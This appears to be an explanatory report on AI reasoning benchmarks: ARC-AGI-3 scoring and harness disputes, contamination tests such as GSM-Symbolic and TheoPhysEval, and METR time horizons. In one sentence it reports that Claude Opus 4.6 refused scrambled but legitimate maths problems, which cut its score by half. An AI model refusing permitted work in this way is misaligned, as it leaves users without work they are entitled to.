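The rule might be to put yellow in the middle of the grid, to put it in the middle of the green shape, or to fill any space the green encloses. Suppose that in a second pair, the whole inside of a large green loop turns yellow, and that in a third, a green U stays unchanged. Only the last rule fits all three pairs, so the player has to find the closed green shapes in the new grid and fill them with yellow.

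People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025 and often requires several rules at once.

ARC-AGI-1 was hard for AI for five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models still did poorly as they grew larger, until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. On ARC-AGI-2, the average person scores 53% or lower and GPT-5.2 had passed that level, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and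 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Some far smaller systems also do surprisingly well. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers that has no training before it is given a puzzle. It learns only from that puzzle's example pairs, and it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. This is a nearly pure case of learning from a few examples, but CompressARC can only do grid puzzles. A system can therefore learn new puzzles efficiently without being general in any ordinary sense.

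### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes how they work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. A model's instructions state only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to enter its moves. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

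The games have codes instead of names, because a name might give players a clue. In cd82, one key rotates a container, another applies paint, and the top left corner of the screen shows a pattern. The player has to realise that the pattern is the goal and that the container has to face the right way before the paint goes on. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 8 of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels. Two others couldn't get past level 2, and ARC Prize suspects that the hard part is getting started.

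ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two models from spring 2026 played the same games. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the effect of the paint key by its sixth, but it never connected either key with the pattern in the corner. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a game about sand or about flooding an area with colour, and it mistook another game for *Breakout*. Both models identified what individual keys did but misjudged their purpose in the game.

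### Scoring a level

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number a person needs:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

- a is the number of actions the AI took to finish the level. Only moves in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them.
- h is the human baseline for that level, also in actions.
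- S is the level's score, where 1 means 100%. A level that the AI doesn't finish scores 0.

ARC Prize squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the AI's actions to penalise blind trial and error. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI finished. For example, an AI that finishes the first four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however well it plays them. The overall score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

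Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at the game ka59 shows the rule at work. Opus finished the first of seven levels in 37 actions and then got stuck. Its published score for the game implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, so the calculation goes like this:

1. The level score is (28 ÷ 37)², or about 57%.
2. The seven levels have weights of 1 to 7, which add up to 28 (the match with the baseline is a coincidence). Level 1 therefore contributes 57% ÷ 28, or about 2%.
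3. The other six levels contribute nothing, so Opus scores about 2% for the game.

Opus played the first level quite well, but its records show that it won by accident. It wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character, and the level could still be won on that assumption. Level 2 required it to match shapes and push things, and it never recovered from its mistake.

### What the human baseline measures

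ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They played for 90 minutes and received at least $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and none of them had seen it before. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median because in some games an early blind choice could inflate a player's count.

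ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the people who tried each game finished every level, not that a typical person can finish them all. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Those who finish still lose marks for using more actions than the baseline, and using 41% more halves the score for a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%. The records contradict the blogger Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

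The forum user momom2 compares the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "under 1% for AI" to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, because ARC Prize first discards the games that people can't solve and then counts only the people who solved the rest. It does less to weaken the conclusion ARC Prize drew in March, since a model that scored 1% was also far behind the average person, who scored 48%.

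The way the human baseline is selected now favours people. In the game sp80, only 2 of 12 people finished the last level, and the baseline is the slower of their two results. A model that matches it has done better than the other ten people, who did not finish the level.

### The scores since March

ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games out of public view and tests the leading models on 55 of them, the "semi-private" set. All the scores below come from those 55 games. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal software, while the Provider Adapter harness uses memory features from the model's developer.

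| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
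| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures from October onwards come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's results page gives one figure per model and doesn't label the harness. The figures for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon probably come from the adapter, because the page shows the adapter figure for models where both the standard-harness and adapter figures are known.

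The models' mistakes changed along with the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first leading model to finish a whole game. ARC Prize, quoted by Alberto, found that Sol usually worked out the rules but then lost because it couldn't combine them into a long plan. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 finished five games that no model had finished before, four of them at or above the human level, according to the news site The Decoder.

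Astra's results also refuted ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need far more actions than people, even when it won, because it would have to explore more. Programs that search by brute force did need far more, but once a leading model understood a game, it generally used about as many actions as a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Which harness tests the model?

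The standard harness carries forward a model's visible replies but not the private reasoning behind them. In July, OpenAI complained that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game afresh at every move, from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own setup kept the private reasoning between moves and summarised a long history instead of dropping the oldest part. On the public games, this raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

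The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI's figure covers the public games and ARC Prize's covers the hidden ones. But Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that companies would then take the test under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published both results.

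One argument for the standard harness is that it treats every company the same. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with it, since a capable system ought to know what is worth writing down. Helpful software can also make a weak model look capable. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, which they had not designed the harness for, Opus scored 0% with or without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the widely quoted increase from 7.8% to 99.9% compares Sol in one harness with Astra in the other. In the standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

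The adapter's defenders can point out that the human testers remembered why they had made their earlier moves, while the standard harness discarded everything the model hadn't written in its reply. OpenAI also trains its models to keep their reasoning, and it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. TNW objects that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system rather than the model OpenAI sells, but any customer can turn these settings on.

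The adapter is therefore fairer for comparing AI with people, and the standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. The choice also changes the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the adapter.

The reason the adapter helps so much is less clear. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and even at the lowest, "none", the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. At that setting, the adapter should have little private reasoning to preserve. Either Astra still does some, or much of the gain comes from how the adapter stores the record of play. In the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Perhaps with no effort it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

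Other developers have gone further and let models write and run code during the game. Strands Agents says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software and 100% with Nvidia's. Opus 5 presumably played the public games, because ARC Prize keeps the others private. These scores need caution, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on the public games just by replaying people's moves. Still, they suggest that Opus 5 can do better than its 30.2% when it has the right tools.

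### Astra's notes

In the standard harness, Astra had to use its visible replies as memory, and it developed a shorthand for them. ARC Prize gives examples from the game s5i5, in which the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan for the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. Another lists where to click for each operation. In the game wa30, Astra noted the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing, and that it was facing west.

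Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra, according to The Decoder, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The notes are good evidence that Astra was tracking rules and positions, not just repeating moves that had worked.

When Astra could also run code, it built tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and deal with moving patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had needed this kind of check in ka59, where it never tested its theory about teleporting. ARC Prize treats these runs separately because its human testers had no computer to program.

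### What the runs cost

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Its best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Testers finished 42% of their attempts on the public games. At that rate, a finished game costs about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of the cost per game of Astra's 99.9% run.

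ARC Prize's second comparison counts only the cost of the electricity that a tester's brain would use, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game. This comparison is much less fair, since Astra's price also has to cover chips, staff and perhaps a profit.

The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how much experience a player needs and does not include how much computing goes into each move. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, in which practice is the scarce resource, but an employer would also want to know how much the computing costs.

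### Whether developers trained on similar games

One of Alberto's readers predicted that companies would beat ARC-AGI-3 by making large collections of similar games and training models on them. A high score would then show experience with this kind of game, and the test would no longer serve its purpose of presenting something completely new.

ARC Prize thinks this happened to its first two tests, whether by accident or on purpose. The paper on ARC-AGI-3 describes how a company could do it. The company asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. It can repeat this millions of times, until almost any hidden puzzle resembles one the model has seen. The foundation's best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as bare numbers. In its reasoning, it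 called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC puzzles use, although the instructions didn't mention them. This shows that Gemini had seen a good deal of ARC material, though Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI had openly trained o3 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

There is no comparable evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize took more precautions this time. It published only 25 games and deliberately made the hidden ones different. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, companies whose models are tested must also agree not to keep the data.

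A model that had trained on the public games might do suspiciously better on them than on the hidden ones. But it is unclear what gap to expect without such training, because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper and as harder in its testing policy.

Astra's efficiency could come from learning very quickly or from practice with similar games, as it could for a person who needs half as many moves as other people in a new game. Practice with the format can clearly raise scores on hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that had to work offline. Contestants prepare specifically for these games, and nobody takes that score as a sign of AGI.

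Still, even a model that had trained on a million similar games would have to discover the rules of each hidden one during play. The human testers had some preparation too, since many had presumably played video games before. If the charge is true, Astra did learn the hidden games, but its score is weak evidence of how it would learn something that doesn't resemble a game on a grid.

Experience with one format hasn't carried over automatically to another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on the first and 2.55% on the second. Part of Sol's drop was due to the harness, but with OpenAI's settings it still scored only 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

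### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it repeated this in September. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, whereas the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and draw on a narrow range of skills. The games also involve only brief learning. The median human attempt took 7.4 minutes, and playing a game does not change a model's weights.

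By Chollet's criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A low score on one such test is enough to show that a system hasn't met this criterion. Even if a system gets a perfect score, someone may find another such task.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Its first scores could help settle the charge about training, because developers will have had little chance to prepare for a new format. If the leading models do well straight away, their ability to learn extends beyond games on a grid. A low score would be harder to interpret. Faisal reports that the new test will target invention, meaning creating new ideas, which many people also find difficult. Unless ordinary people do well on it, a model that fails could still learn as well as they do.

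## Whether high scores show reasoning or familiarity with the test

A model can get a question right by working out the answer or by having seen the question before. Training text includes much of the public internet, so it often contains published test questions, or close copies of them, along with the answers. Researchers call this contamination. It makes a high score hard to interpret, because the score may reflect familiarity with the test rather than reasoning.

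Researchers have three main ways to separate reasoning from recall. They can change the surface details of a known problem so that a memorised answer is wrong, write new problems and keep them unpublished, or set problems that nobody has solved.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024, the best models got about 95% of them right. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The steps to the answer stay the same, so a model that reasons should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals.

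They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are the scores of 4 of the 25 models:

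| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. They lowered GPT-4o's score by only a tenth of a point, and a model that gets 87 questions right could easily have got 84 or 90 on another hundred of the same kind. Extra conditions would make the questions harder for people too. The irrelevant remarks lowered scores the most, and that drop is harder to explain in other ways. Still, school problems rarely include useless facts, so a child might also assume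 that the small kiwis matter. The paper compares the models with what one would expect of a pupil rather than with real pupils' scores.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of names and numbers on 20 of the models. A model that fails one version of a question is more likely to fail the others, so 50 versions don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases, so some models had apparently been failing at arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their result isn't significant under some statistical assumptions, but they doubt that such testing adds much. The re-evaluation did not cover the irrelevant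 remarks.

### Longer puzzles

Several of the same researchers at Apple then made problems longer instead of rewording them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size in *The Illusion of Thinking*. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for 5 disks and 255 for 8. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

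The researchers tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. The drop came at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and mostly at three pairs of people in River Crossing, a version that takes only 11 moves. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution procedure in the instructions didn't help.

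The same month, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published a reply written largely by Claude Opus. It makes three main objections:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to do the impossible.
- A list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens per move. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13.
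- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models could solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection about length doesn't explain the rest of their result. A solution for eight disks fits in about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40. If they had only been cutting a long answer short, the moves they did list would have been correct.

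Occasional slips, which are a problem of reliability more than of understanding, could still explain much of the failure in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets 99% of its moves right has less than an 8% chance of making 255 correct moves in a row. But the same model would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle about 90% of the time, so slips can't explain the failures there. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seen few of them. The contrast between the two puzzles is the paper's best evidence that the models rely on recall. Lawsen's programs don't refute it, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

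### Altered questions and newer models

In later tests, rewording questions hurts performance less, at least in mathematics. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 questions as *GSM-Symbolic*. Among the models tested, only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, collapsed when questions contained distracting material. The stronger models also mostly handled new wording and formats.

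Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They used 13 methods, such as reversing the order of the words, and nearly always told the model how to undo the change. On average, scores fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some open models' scores fell by about half. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack.

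Such tests measure reading as well as mathematics. On one year's problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same in both layouts, so the difference has to come from decoding the text.

Results on computer code are more mixed. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a program will do. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the behavior of about 99% of the programs with the benchmark's own inputs but only about 80% with changed inputs, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the changed ones. When a changed input made the program crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the error only 15% of the time, compared with 72% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had learned to expect programs in such tests to run to the end.

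The newest models can also depend on familiar material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws in software, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, according to the company blog noze. The new version may be harder, but Astra's perfect score probably depended partly on flaws described in its training data. A model that reasons well in one subject can therefore rely on memory in another, so researchers have to check each benchmark separately.

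### Problems kept out of print

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished, and collected 50. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Contributors often changed a calculation from one of their recent papers. For example, one contributor changed a calculation about a kind of black hole from five dimensions to four.

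With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34 and the open model GLM 5.3 got 21. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem, the mistake one would expect if they were matching the question to the nearest published example. Astra adapted the formulas correctly.

Chandra and colleagues asked the contributors not to publish their solutions soon. One solution appeared in print, but only after the test. They can't rule out every leak, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. As a further check, they ran the test without web access, and Astra and Opus each scored 46. Some problems depend on formulas that a physicist would have to look up, so the models must have memorised large parts of the literature. This clearly helps them, but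 a memorised formula is not itself the answer to a new problem.

The best evidence against a leak comes from mistakes in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found that the specialists' solutions contained errors and Astra had been right each time. A model that had memorised a leaked key would have repeated the errors.

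TheoPhysEval grades only the number, which can be correct even when the argument is unsound. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also examines derivations. In 43 of its 106 problems, it changes the theoretical conditions behind a published result. Models' remaining failures include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark whose questions are not public, though models may search the web for mathematics that could help. But OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, the hardest level, along with their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20. If OpenAI had trained a model on its 28, the model should do better on those than on Epoch's 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those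 it didn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

A leak is unlikely to have raised Astra's score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 by much. If Epoch still holds back a similar share of the problems, Astra must have solved at least 94% of the held-back ones, even if all its mistakes were among them.

Errors in a test can also distort its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the group found issues with two problems, and that these issues had affected earlier scores. In one case, the automatic grader was at fault.

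### Problems nobody had solved

Solving a supposedly open problem rules out memorisation only if no solution has already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found existing published solutions.

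Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had considered the problem hard for eight decades. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone* that if a human had submitted the proof, he would have accepted it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Bloom signed the accompanying paper.

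Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the proof used existing tools in a new setting. The proof meets Mirzadeh and colleagues' own definition of logical reasoning, which is taking logical steps towards a novel goal. A sceptic could call the use of existing tools an elaborate kind of familiarity, but most human proofs use them too.

The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is a less clear example. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents working on it. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem, and OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, part of the idea came from people, although the agents still had to turn it into a proof.

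### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest case against recall is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic both published on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Solving it means determining whether some choice of values satisfies every condition.

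Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Researchers had found methods that take about 1.31<sup>n</sup>, and lecture notes from MIT introduce such methods to explain why people believed the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it in 1999, conjectured that nobody could bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. More formally, there is a fixed number δ greater than zero such that every method needs at least

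$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps on the hardest puzzles. To refute this, one needs a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An exponent of n / log₂ n would do, for example. With 1,024 variables, that gives about 10<sup>31</sup> steps, compared with 10<sup>120</sup> for the older methods and 10<sup>308</sup> for trying everything.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of such a method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model reached a nearly identical proof the same day, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that OpenAI's method can also count how many combinations satisfy the conditions. That method is still too slow to settle the more famous question of whether P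 equals NP.

Three specialists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read. Both companies also had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker result about speed than its paper does, but that result still refutes the hypothesis. Lean can't check whether its user has stated the right theorem, so people still have to compare the formal statement with the original hypothesis, which is much easier than checking the whole proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

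Recall can't explain the result, because the literature contained no such method and many papers assumed that none existed. Anthropic counts more than 800 that relied on the hypothesis. If the model had repeated the prevailing view, its answer would have been that the hypothesis was probably true. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it, as he recalls in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), but his doubts didn't provide an algorithm for a model to copy.

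The only odd fact is that two companies' models found nearly the same proof on the same day. Perhaps earlier research had brought the answer close enough for any sufficiently capable model to find. If so, the models had less left to work out, but they still had to finish the proof. A leaked human proof seems an unlikely explanation, since publishing it would have made its author famous.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also could not have been a memorised answer, because the problem had been open for nearly 170 years, according to Scientific American. The hypothesis says where a certain function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is weaker evidence about what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude.

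### Success where a computer can check the answer

Nearly all these successes are in fields where a computer can check the answer. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of problems while a program marks its attempts, and they can have a finished system make many attempts and keep one that passes. So a critic can accept that models reason in mathematics and still doubt that they would reason as well about a diplomatic crisis or an ambiguous experiment.

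To produce the proofs, the model has to propose promising steps. A checker rejects bad arguments but doesn't supply good ones, and even a one-page proof has far too many possible wordings to find by blind trial and error.

The critic's doubt about other fields is harder to dismiss. Chandra and colleagues point out that physics research reaches a calculation with a definite answer only after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation. As of October 2026, agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in physics. In the researchers' experience, agents are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and the problems they invent tend to be about dull details. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions, but models are also still poor at judging research proposals. Even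 in the case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people had found the question and recognised its importance.

To answer the objection, a model would have to succeed at a task that no program could have marked at the time. For example, it could choose an unexplained observation in physics or biology, propose a cause, and predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. The researchers would publish all its predictions in advance, so that nobody could later select only the correct ones, and ask specialists to predict the same results. If the experiments then showed the model to be right more often than the specialists, including on points where most of them disagreed with it, automatic checking could not explain its success. In mathematics, the equivalent would be a new concept that mathematicians build on for years, because Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is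 worth proving.

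## Whether ability on tests carries over to long, open-ended work

A proof is a single task with a clear end, whereas most jobs involve a series of connected tasks, many of them badly defined. Several positions on AGI depend on whether models can do that kind of work. Todd's case depends on how models handle projects that last more than a couple of days, Hendrycks and colleagues' case depends on models' memory, and the position in OpenAI's charter depends on how models perform at paid work in general.

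### Timing tasks on people

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

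1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark the result.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the length at which it crosses 80%.

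One can write the curve as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent solves 9 in 10 of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 7 in 10 of the one-hour tasks, 3 in 10 of the four-hour tasks and 1 in 10 of the 16-hour tasks. These results are symmetrical around two hours, because one hour is half of two hours and four hours is double it, while 15 minutes is an eighth of it and 16 hours is eight times it. The best-fitting curve therefore crosses 50% at two hours. k is close to 1, which puts the 80% horizon at about half an hour.

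A two-hour task is one that takes people two hours, and agents that succeed at it are usually several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

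The figures below come from METR, Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The figures for Astra come from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
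| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. The horizon would grow about threefold in a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

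### Running out of long tasks

METR can find the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that a model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January but still had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and by May METR had warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

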